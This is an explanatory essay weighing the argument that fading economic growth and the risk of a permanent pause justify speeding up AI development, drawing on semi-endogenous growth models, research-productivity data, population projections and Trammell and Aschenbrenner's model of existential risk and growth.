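# Stagnation risk as an argument for accelerating AI development

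## The argument and the terms it uses

Stagnation risk is the possibility that technological progress and income growth slow to almost nothing and stay there. Two centuries of growth have transformed ordinary life. According to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, about 84 percent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820. By the late 2010s, on a slightly different poverty line, fewer than 10 percent did. Some economists, investors and philosophers fear that this growth is running out. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do the work of scientists and engineers might keep it going, so some of them oppose slowing AI down and others want to speed it up. Their opponents think advanced AI could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans, and they want more time to make it safe.

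Laid out in full, the argument for speed runs like this:

1. Without transformative AI, growth in technology and income will fade.
2. A world without growth is costly or dangerous to live in.
3. Transformative AI would restart progress.
4. Delaying transformative AI therefore has a price.
5. A pause in AI development, once begun, might never end.
6. Therefore AI development should go faster.

Few people defend all six lines with equal conviction. Four of them concern questions of fact: whether growth will fade, whether a stagnant world is dangerous, what AI would do for research, and how pauses end. These questions call for very different evidence, from growth statistics to the history of arms control. The other two lines, the harm from delay and the case for speed, follow from the answers if the argument works.

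### Terms

Stagnation here means a long period in which technology and income per person grow at close to zero. A world would be stagnant if its medicine, energy sources and average income were the same in 2300 as in 2100. People who speak of a "Great Stagnation" often mean only slower growth, but even at 1 percent a year, income per person doubles in about 70 years. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects to the word "stagnation" because MacAskill applies it to any society without economic growth, which discredits in advance everyone who might choose such a society. The complaint about tone is fair, but the definition above leaves open whether stagnation is bad, which the second premise has to establish.

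Decline is a long period in which population, technology or income per person falls. The economist Chad Jones has modelled one way it could happen, in which birth rates stay low, the population shrinks, and the flow of new ideas slows with it. He presented the model in *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a session at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

Transformative AI is AI that can do most human research and work, and that affects economic growth at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For example, a system would qualify if it could run the laboratories, clinical trials and factories behind a new drug, and do the same in most other industries. The ability to write excellent computer code would not be enough on its own.

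An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-run potential. Examples include a pandemic that killed everyone and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Stagnation can also qualify, but only if it is permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 scheme, summarised by Goff (2025), lists "permanent stagnation" as one of four classes, alongside extinction, a technologically mature civilisation with irredeemable flaws, and a good future that later goes to ruin. Two hundred years of standstill followed by new growth would be a grave loss to the people who lived through it, but a small one compared with the millions of years that might follow. *Existential risk is badly named* argues that most ethical views give strong reasons to prevent extinction, whereas the badness of lost potential depends on what sort of future one thinks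 desirable.

State risk is danger that accumulates with every year spent in a certain condition, such as living with nuclear arsenals. If each year carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear war that ended civilisation, the cumulative risk would reach almost 10 percent in a century and 63 percent in a thousand years. Transition risk is one-off danger from passing a threshold, such as the first deployment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Moving faster reduces state risk if progress leads out of the dangerous condition, while waiting reduces transition risk if somebody uses the time to prepare.

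The remaining two terms concern whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, curing ageing in 2040 rather than 2080 would be an enormous gain, because a large share of the people now alive would otherwise die in between. The impersonal view counts the value of all possible future lives, including lives that our choices bring about. On this view, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the eight billion people now living. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate by Bostrom of well over 10^23 future lives. Longtermists, who hold that influencing the long-run future for the better is a key moral priority, mostly rely on the impersonal view, though Barnett's essay shows that one can assess AI without it.

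### Where the argument can break

MacAskill worries that growth will fade as new ideas get harder to find and birth rates fall, but it might not. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) interprets him as calling stagnation inevitable. The argument for accelerating AI requires only a substantial chance of stagnation, which is enough reason to want insurance against it. But there may be a less drastic form of insurance. The progress studies community, a loose circle of writers and researchers who ask what makes living standards rise, also fears the end of growth. *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* describes its remedy as learning how progress works and then fixing the academic and economic institutions that have let it slow. If that succeeded, growth would continue without transformative AI, even if everything else in the argument were true.

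Stagnation could also be tolerable. Income might level off at a high level in a peaceful world that had got rid of its worst weapons. People would miss out on further improvements and still die of old age, but the yearly chance of catastrophe could be tiny. How dangerous a plateau is depends on which technologies the world has when growth stops.

The third premise, that AI would restart progress, can fail even if AI itself keeps improving. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. But research is only one stage in a longer process, and a bottleneck, meaning a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become, could occur at another stage. Barnett points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not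 have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He uses this example to argue for general-purpose AI workers over specialised medical AI, but it also suggests that a surge in automated research may not raise incomes on the same schedule.

The harm from delay differs from the other items on the list because it can exist even if the premises about stagnation are false. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. If AI would have saved many of the people who die during a year's delay, the delay causes those deaths whether the economy is booming or stagnant. The argument from lives lost is therefore separate from the argument from fading growth, and refuting one does not refute the other. Both assume that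 AI would deliver the expected benefits, and neither shows that the harm from delay is too great to accept.

Finally, the argument assumes that a pause could become a permanent freeze, meaning a pause, ban or licensing regime that in practice never ends. A company that stops to run safety tests has a strong commercial reason to start again when a rival catches up, but a worldwide ban with inspectors and a bureaucracy behind it would be harder to end. For longtermists this premise may be the most important. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets out their usual reasoning: an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while faster progress only brings a good future forward a little, so even a small cut in risk is worth a long wait. That reasoning assumes that the good future still arrives. If a pause becomes permanent and no other technology can do what AI would have done,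 the cautious choice may also forfeit most future value.

### Three conclusions that people run together

The people who use parts of this argument want different things. Technology investors, including Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, have given it its widest audience. Growth economists are more cautious. Ben Jones and Chad Jones treat an AI-driven explosion of growth and a shrinking world with few new ideas as two possibilities within similar models. What We Owe The Future's notes add that much of the economic literature sets aside both near-zero and faster-than-exponential growth because neither fits the record of the industrial era. Bostrom's 2026 paper analyses the interests of people already alive, and Barnett argues for acceleration mainly on their behalf. Longtermists are divided. Some would accept long delays for small cuts in extinction risk, while others consider permanent stagnation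 a catastrophe in itself. MacAskill took stagnation seriously in his book but has since turned to preparing for very rapid AI progress, as he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. At the far end, advocates of a pause such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster from superintelligence as close to certain and call for a global ban on advanced AI.

The weakest conclusion anyone draws is that the world should not ban advanced AI for ever. This follows if AI would bring large benefits and the risk of building it will be low enough to accept at some date, perhaps a distant one. Someone who wants a fifty-year moratorium can agree. On Bostrom's reading, even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty has no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Fading growth is directly relevant to this conclusion, since the losses from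 a permanent ban would mount for as long as civilisation lasted.

"Do not slow AI down" is a much stronger claim, because it has to win a comparison year by year. Counting only the lives of people now living, a year's delay is worthwhile when

Δp × N > D,

where Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone, N is the number of people alive and D is the number who die because AI came a year later. Take N as 8 billion. At 170,000 deaths a day, D is at most about 62 million, and it gets that high only if AI would prevent every death from the moment it arrived. The break-even value of Δp is then just under 0.8 percentage points. Barnett's own judgements fit on either side of this line: he would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten points, and would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The sum is crude. Counting future generations would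 push the threshold down a long way, and counting the better lives that AI might bring to the living would push it up. But it does locate the disagreement, which is over Δp. Barnett thinks that delay would barely lower the risk, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through wide use and not through long preparation. Advocates of a pause reply that nobody gets to learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

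An accelerationist in the literal sense, someone who wants transformative AI to arrive earlier than it otherwise would, must also believe that the present pace is too slow and that the gains from going faster are at least as large as the loss of time for safety work. A commenter called titotal objected to Barnett that if society makes technology safe by adapting to it as it spreads, very quick change leaves less room to adapt. Barnett's argument from experience is a good reason not to halt deployment but a poor reason to speed it up. The preferred pace can also differ by stage. Bostrom suggests moving fast until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before releasing it in full.

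METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the firm was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) described quick gains in the skills that AI research needs. Yet Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing from OpenAI's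 and Google's internal data that AI's performance on real work is falling increasingly behind the forecasts.

Either reading poses a difficulty for the argument that stagnation is a reason to go faster. Growth fades over decades, so if transformative AI is a few years off at the present pace, the world will not stagnate first unless somebody stops the technology for good. That is a reason to resist a permanent freeze, but it has no bearing on whether AI should arrive in four years or six. If Naam is right that transformative AI is much further away, stagnation has time to do harm and an earlier arrival would be worth more, but it is also less clear that spending more on today's methods would bring it about.

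## Why growth might fade without AI

Economists who study long-run growth trace most of it to new ideas, including vaccines, chip designs and better ways of running a warehouse. Any number of people can use an idea at once. An employer with a million office workers has to buy a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Chad Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, builds a theory of growth on this property. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, which grows only as fast as people can add to it. The fear of stagnation rests on the claims that each further step of progress takes more of these people and that their number will eventually stop rising.

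### The growth equation

Economists call Jones's approach semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The core is one equation:

growth of A = c × R × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and "growth of A" is its percentage growth per year. R is research effort, roughly the number of people looking for new ideas. The constant c converts effort into progress, and the exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. The product c × A^(−β) is research productivity, the technological progress that a unit of research effort yields. Jones's full version also has an exponent on R, because two laboratories may make the same discovery. The simple form sets that exponent to one.

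If β is zero, research productivity stays constant, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) says that most growth theory of the preceding decade assumed this. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers achieves less growth each year. Growth then holds steady only if research effort keeps expanding, and the steady rate equals the growth rate of research effort, R, divided by β. With β = 2, research effort has to grow by 4 percent a year to support technological growth of 2 percent.

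"Harder" here refers to percentage gains. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentage gains can get harder just because 1 percent of a large number is a bigger step than 1 percent of a small one, but if β is above 1, steps of a fixed size get harder too. With β = 2, every doubling of technology doubles the research needed for the same absolute gain.

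### How fast research productivity has fallen

To measure the decline across the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues compared research output with research effort, decade by decade from the 1930s. They measured output by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. For effort, they used national spending on intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but includes software, books and films. They divided this spending by the earnings of college-educated men to convert it into an effective number of researchers.

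Research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth gradually slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. It fell by about 5 percent a year, halving every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort; slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

The total could mislead if research in each industry were as productive as ever and the extra researchers were spread over more kinds of product, so the economists looked at individual technologies. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The productivity of research on crop yields fell by roughly 5 percent a year. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just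 over one by 2006.

There are exceptions to the decline in research productivity. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining, and one of two measures for cotton improved throughout. Among 469 listed companies with data comparable across three decades, 12 percent raised their research productivity. Still, the general pattern is decline, and correcting for duplicated work only slows the economy-wide rate to about 4 percent a year. According to an OECD essay, broader measures of American agricultural progress have slowed too, and a changing climate or worse pests cannot easily explain the slowdown.

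Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is only 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy in the 2017 working paper. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so each unit of progress made further progress only slightly harder. Productivity dropped anyway because companies hired so many researchers and advanced so far. MacAskill's notes use a value of roughly 3 for the whole economy, taken from the published version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

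Research productivity has been falling for a long time, and this has not stopped growth so far. The notes to What We Owe The Future estimate that it has fallen at least 500-fold since 1800, while the leading economies kept growing at fairly similar rates. The estimate is rough and relies on a handful of case studies for the nineteenth century, when hardly anyone kept research accounts. But the direction is plausible, so falling research productivity cannot by itself establish that growth will end. The case for stagnation also requires a reason why research effort will stop expanding.

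### Why MacAskill uses a lower β

A β of 3 means that each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the one before. MacAskill thinks this figure is probably too pessimistic for living standards. Better technology also makes it worthwhile to build more machines and factories, and total factor productivity leaves out the income from this extra capital.

Leopold Aschenbrenner recalculated β using American income per person, which rose 3.7-fold between 1950 and 2014, or about 2 percent a year. Research effort rose about 12-fold over the same period, or 4 percent a year. Dividing the growth rate of research effort by that of income gives a β of 2, so each doubling of income per person needs four times as much research.

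What We Owe The Future notes that this estimate could be wrong in either direction. Income growth includes one-off gains unrelated to technology, which would make the true β higher than 2. But statistics on formal research probably exaggerate how much research has grown, and correcting for that would lower β. For example, a mechanic who improved a loom on the factory floor in 1930 appeared in no research budget, whereas an engineer doing similar work today often does.

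### A worked example

Suppose β is 2, technology is initially growing at 2 percent a year, and research effort stays constant. The equation implies that the square of A rises each year by 4 percent of its starting value. Doubling technology means quadrupling that square, which requires adding 300 percent of the starting value. At 4 percent of that value a year, this takes 75 years. The next doubling, which takes the square from 4 to 16 times its starting value, takes 300 years, and the one after that takes 1,200.

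Under these assumptions, growth falls to 0.5 percent a year after the first doubling and to about 0.1 percent after the second. Growth would be markedly slower in 75 years, but it would not get close to zero for centuries.

If research effort falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's level. The square of A, the level of technology, can then rise to at most five times its starting value, so technology never exceeds about 2.2 times today's level.

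The table repeats the calculation for other values of β, always starting from growth of 2 percent a year.

| β | First doubling, constant effort | Second doubling, constant effort | Ceiling if effort shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 years | 35 years | 7.4 times today's level |
| 1 | 50 years | 100 years | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 75 years | 300 years | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 117 years | 933 years | 1.9 times |

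If research effort stays constant, the outcome depends almost entirely on β, but if effort shrinks, there is a ceiling in every row of the table, even the one where ideas never get harder to find. A sceptic who rejects the measurements of research productivity therefore still has to address the effect of a shrinking population.

### Where the extra researchers came from

Research effort can grow because there are more people, because a larger share of them do research, or because each researcher gets better at it. American income per person has grown 2 percent a year since the 1950s, and Jones breaks that growth down into its sources.

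| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Longer education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and capital | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Growing population | 0.3 |

The numbers are rough. The third row mainly reflects falling discrimination, which let women and Black Americans into jobs that suited their talents, and Jones stresses how uncertain that estimate is. The split between the last two rows depends on a value he assumes, because the data cannot separate them.

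Only workforce growth can continue indefinitely, and it is one of the smallest sources of growth. Americans went from about 4 years of schooling in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but graduation rates have been flat since the 1990s. Neither the share of people in work nor the share in research can exceed 100 percent. If the other sources stopped contributing and the workforce kept growing at 1 percent a year, Jones's numbers imply long-run growth of about a third of a percent a year, or zero if the workforce stayed constant.

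How quickly growth would fall towards its long-run rate also depends on β. Jones considers an economy whose technology grows at 2 percent a year when only 1 percent is sustainable. Growth would fall to 1.5 percent in 14 years if β were 3, but would take about two centuries to do so if β were the same as in the chip industry.

Raising the share of income spent on research can increase growth only temporarily, and much of past growth has already come from it. The share could still rise a lot as the world gets richer. The United States spent 3.1 percent of GDP on research and development in 2019, though firms report that the official category captures only 55 percent of what they spend on innovation. What We Owe The Future illustrates how unusual the recent past has been. If the number of scientists grows by 3 percent a year and careers last 50 years, 77 percent of all the scientists who have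 ever lived are alive at any given time. The number of scientists cannot keep growing at that rate indefinitely once the population stops growing.

### A shrinking population

Ideas cross borders, so a single country's birth rate matters little to its own growth. Luxembourg, for example, relies mostly on discoveries made elsewhere. The relevant population is that of the whole world, or at least of the part with access to laboratories and universities.

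A population replaces itself when women have slightly more than two children each on average. According to What We Owe The Future, China's rate may have fallen to 1.3 in 2020 and India's to 2.0, which put India below replacement for the first time. A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because large generations born earlier are still having children and growing old, but then it shrinks. At a world average of 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be almost 30 percent smaller than the last. The population would then decline by about 1 percent a year, as in the worked example.

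Demographers disagree about when world population will peak. MacAskill relied on a 2020 projection from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation that it would peak soon after mid-century and fall substantially by 2100. In 2019 the United Nations expected growth to slow but continue until the end of the century. Its 2024 revision brought the peak forward to the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion people. *After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, argues that population will keep falling after the peak unless birth rates recover, and that smaller generations will make fewer of the discoveries that benefit everyone.

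In Jones's model of a shrinking population, *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, so income per person levels off while the population keeps falling towards zero. Income doesn't decline because the model assumes that no knowledge is lost. According to the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, the result also holds in the rival models where β is zero, as in the table's first row.

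The ceiling on technology could be higher than the example suggests. If the world immediately raised the share of people in research tenfold, all future research would add up to 1,000 years' worth at today's level, and with β = 2 technology could reach 6.4 times its current level. Life would then be very different from ours, but technology would still have a ceiling, and getting near it would take several lifetimes.

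### What could keep growth going

MacAskill compares a world with a shrinking population to one in which all new technology has to come from Switzerland. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, reviewing MacAskill's book for Crooked Timber, replies that neither MacAskill nor Jones seriously considers educating a large part of humanity to Swiss standards. This is a fair criticism of MacAskill's chapter but less fair to Jones, whose 2022 review article gives "finding new Einsteins" in China and India, and among women everywhere, as a main reason growth might not slow.

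Better schools and open careers could do a lot to sustain growth. If they raised the world's research effort eightfold over a century, effort would grow by about 2.1 percent a year, which with β = 2 supports technological growth of about 1 percent a year. Poor countries would benefit long before their new scientists discovered anything. However, projections of a population peak assume that girls will stay in school longer and that more women will have access to contraception. The same education that would supply more researchers also tends to lower the number of children, so this remedy postpones the problem and may make the later decline steeper.

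Better scientific institutions would also help for a while. In the equation they raise c, and doubling c has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, eventually leaving technology about 40 percent higher than it would have been. In his notes, MacAskill considers a reform that lifts growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year for a century, which he calls enormously difficult. At the end, people would be about 63 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, a huge benefit, but growth would then fall back.

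Bloom and colleagues mention two explanations that support a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Established firms may have turned to defensive research, which protects their market position without producing much that is new, and cuts in basic research may have hurt everybody else. To the extent that these explanations are right, some of the lost productivity is recoverable and the true β is lower. The paper does not estimate how much they explain. Defensive research by big companies is a poor explanation for what happened in cancer trials, so it is unlikely to account for all of the lost productivity.

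Jones's analysis of education suggests that producing better researchers, as some people hope to do, would probably not be enough to sustain growth. A researcher who is twice as capable counts as two researchers, which is a one-off gain. To replace population growth, ability would have to rise by a constant percentage for ever, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that education works that way. A society that cloned its best physicists or selected embryos for intelligence might get more out of each generation, and Mu-Ming Poo, one of the scientists who cloned macaque monkeys, said in 2018 that there was no technical barrier to cloning humans. Genetic enhancement might have a higher limit than schooling, but nobody knows how high, and the first enhanced scientists would need more than twenty years to grow up.

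Groups with many children are a stronger objection to the claim that stagnation would be permanent than to the claim that it will happen. A community of one million people that doubled every 30 years would number 8 billion after 13 generations, or about 390 years. Its members would have to keep having about four surviving children per woman, and the children would have to stay. If half of them left and adopted the habits of the wider society, the community would not grow. The record of fast-growing religions is ambiguous on this point. The notes to What We Owe The Future cite research attributing the rise of the Mormons more to conversion than to births, and conversion often comes with a high rate of exit. Economic self-interest would not bring about the recovery either, because having more children would make a country richer only after hundreds of years, once there were enough people to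 restart progress.

The slowdown in measured productivity could be partly an illusion. A Google search costs nothing, so it enters GDP only through the advertising it sells, and most of its value to the person searching is left out. MacAskill gives two replies. First, economists who have tried to correct for free digital services usually find that they account for a small part of the slowdown. Second, measurement error could explain the slowdown only if it were larger now than in the past, and the old statistics also missed much of the value of the telephone, electric light and running water. The second reply is stronger, though it rests on a judgement about how much those things were worth. Better GDP figures would only modestly shrink the measured fall in research productivity, because most of that fall comes from the growth in research effort.

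Schliesser's more serious objection is to using such models over very long periods. He calls Jones's model a dressed-up version of the 1956 Solow–Swan growth model, which understates the difference, since Solow and Swan took technological progress as given and Jones tries to explain it. But small errors in any growth model compound over centuries, and if nobody fully understands what caused the industrial revolution, nobody can rule out another leap with quite different causes. Jones himself says, in the conclusion Schliesser quotes, that his results are not a forecast, and he lists ways they could fail: automated research, an end to ageing and death, or the spread of high-fertility groups.

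The objection weakens the claim that growth will stop for thousands of years much more than the claim that it will slow over the next hundred. The slowdown requires only that schooling stays near its present length and that birth rates do not recover, and both patterns are already visible in the data. The longer standstill requires that nobody ever finds a way round the shortage of researchers. AI that does the research is an obvious candidate, which MacAskill himself named to 80,000 Hours in 2022.

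## Why standing still could be dangerous

A civilisation that stopped inventing would keep the weapons it already had. It would still know how to build nuclear missiles and make viruses deadlier, but it would never get the better vaccines, earlier warnings of outbreaks and other defences that might have made this knowledge harmless. Some people who worry about human extinction therefore fear that a world without growth would eventually destroy itself. This is a much stronger claim than saying that its people would miss out on higher incomes.

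MacAskill argues that if technology had stopped in the 1920s, people would have gone on burning coal and oil until they ran short or badly damaged the climate, because nothing else could have replaced those fuels on the necessary scale. He thinks today's level of technology is unsustainable too, and that the way out is again to invent more.

The notes to What We Owe The Future cite at least 25 close calls with nuclear war during the Cold War. They also estimate that laboratories have had roughly one accidental infection for every 250 full-time workers. Official reports concluded that Britain's 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease probably came from a company working on vaccines against it. None of these events came close to killing everyone, and we can only guess at the chance that something will. In November 2021, forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus implied a 0.6 percent chance,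 or about 0.008 percent a year, that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 95 percent of people by 2100. Up to about 400 million people could survive such a pandemic.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose estimate of β MacAskill borrowed, turned the worry into an economic model in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). He suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. People are now advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. In *Securing posterity*, his account of the paper for general readers in Works in Progress, he compares humanity to a ship in a stormy ocean. If it stays where it is, a big enough wave will sink it sooner or later, so the crew should sail for the far shore as fast as they can.

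### The cumulative hazard

The mathematics is clearest in a later version that Aschenbrenner wrote with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start by assuming that the yearly hazard, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year, depends only on the level of technology. They write the level of technology as A and the hazard at that level as δ(A). Adding up the hazard over the whole future gives a total, X:

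X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

probability of survival = e^(−X)

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, and dividing by it gives the time civilisation spends at each level. A level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.01 to X if civilisation takes ten years to pass through it, and 0.005 if it takes five. Faster progress therefore lowers X, even if it brings more dangerous levels sooner, because civilisation has to pass through those levels anyway and spends less time at them.

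The table shows the chance of getting through the dangerous range of technology, assuming a hazard of 0.1 percent a year within that range and no hazard beyond it. It also includes the much lower Metaculus-based figure for comparison.

| Years in the dangerous range | Survival at 0.1% a year | Survival at 0.008% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 92.3% |
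| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 44.9% |

Doubling the speed of progress cuts the crossing from 100 years to 50 and raises the chance of survival by 4.6 percentage points in the first column and 0.4 in the second. If progress stops permanently inside the range, X grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero under either hazard.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose parameters that put today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Stern's figure is often cited, but it is an assumption that nobody has measured. For natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, they cite an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, so almost all the danger in their model comes from human activity.

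The certainty of eventual catastrophe is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the catastrophe may be very far off. At a hazard of 0.008 percent a year, a stagnant civilisation would have better than even odds of lasting 8,000 years. The certainty also depends on the hazard staying above some fixed level forever, but governments can scrap warheads, close risky laboratories and settle disputes without inventing anything. The hazard would probably not reach zero, because people would still know how to make the weapons, but it could fall a long way. The simplest version of the model leaves this out because it assumes that only technology can change the hazard.

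Growth doesn't guarantee survival. If the annual risk of catastrophe falls only slowly as technology advances, eventual catastrophe can be certain at the present pace of progress, though a permanent acceleration may make survival possible. If the annual risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Aschenbrenner argues that we should ignore this case, because nothing we do in it can secure a long future, and act as if survival is possible. This makes sense for someone who cares only about whether humanity lasts for millions of years. But anyone who also cares about their grandchildren has a reason to delay a catastrophe they can't prevent. A civilisation that stays at an annual risk of 0.1 percent lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that grows quickly into a permanent annual risk of 0.5 percent lasts about 200. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration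 can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

### Why wealth might buy safety

So far nothing in the model explains why the hazard should ever fall. Technology seems to have raised it over the past century, and the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert a temporary time of perils without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that richer people will pay more for safety.

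In the fuller model, A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky production. The yearly hazard is

δ = k × A^a × x^b

where k is a constant and b is larger than a. In their main illustration a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and put all the gains into safety, x halves, which cuts the hazard to a quarter. Together the two changes leave the hazard at half of what it was.

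Whether people will make that sacrifice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from one more dollar. When γ is above 1, that value falls by more than half, while the person's life improves and becomes more worth protecting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a well-run society then spends so much on safety that the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely. When γ is 1 or below, the hazard falls too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is certain. They set γ to 1.5, which they call a central estimate from macroeconomics.

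The hazard in this model rises and then falls as people get richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in air and water pollution. Aschenbrenner also points to the pandemics of 1918 and 2020. In 1918, American cities kept their restrictions for about a month on average, though the flu was arguably deadlier than COVID-19 and killed younger people. In 2020, much richer countries shut down much of normal life. The comparison fits his theory, but one pair of pandemics is weak evidence. The people of 1918 were also fighting a world war and could not work from home.

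In the simulation the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent some 25 years from now, and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. A sudden leap equal to ten years of technological growth would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. These figures imply that a one-off risk of disaster just over 1 percent during the leap would cancel the benefit.

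Stagnation does far more harm in this model than a ten-year leap does good, even if growth never stops completely. With the same parameters, survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. In the previous section's worked example, with a constant number of researchers and β at 2, technology eventually grows only with the square root of time. The hazard would still fall, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard would grow without limit. On these assumptions, the gradual slowdown in growth that Jones describes is enough to make an eventual catastrophe certain.

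This argument assumes that governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety. It doesn't require them to care about the distant future, only to protect their own citizens sensibly, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real policy falls far short of that. A country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Clean air in Los Angeles mostly benefits people who live there, so the history of pollution may be a poor guide to how governments will handle global risks.

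Military rivalry makes the problem worse. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, includes the objection that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and will do so however much they consume. The nuclear arms race supports this. The United States was the richest large country when it built tens of thousands of warheads, and its wealth made the build-up easier to afford. Wealth probably makes people willing to pay more for safety, but it doesn't give rivals a way to disarm together.

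### Where arriving sooner does not help

The formula covers state risk, the danger of living at a given level of technology, but not transition risk, the danger of moving to a new one. Suppose that progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all ten is 90.4 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping before the first experiment would avoid the danger altogether, so if all risk were of this kind, permanent stagnation would be the safest policy.

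Speed can also make the experiments more or less dangerous, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the time, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ is one half, the total falls by about 30 percent.

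Good policy strengthens the case for acceleration. With a well-run government and the parameters above, a brief acceleration lowers the total if ζ is below 5 and society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety. This result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, protects people from every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory needs its own airlocks and filters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula exaggerates this shared protection, and they don't present it as a thorough study of transition risk.

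In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when both kinds of risk are present, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper for business readers, the safest rate may be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM's conclusion that slowing progress usually makes civilisation's failure more likely goes too far. A positive safest rate rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but that rate could still be lower than the current rate of technological growth.

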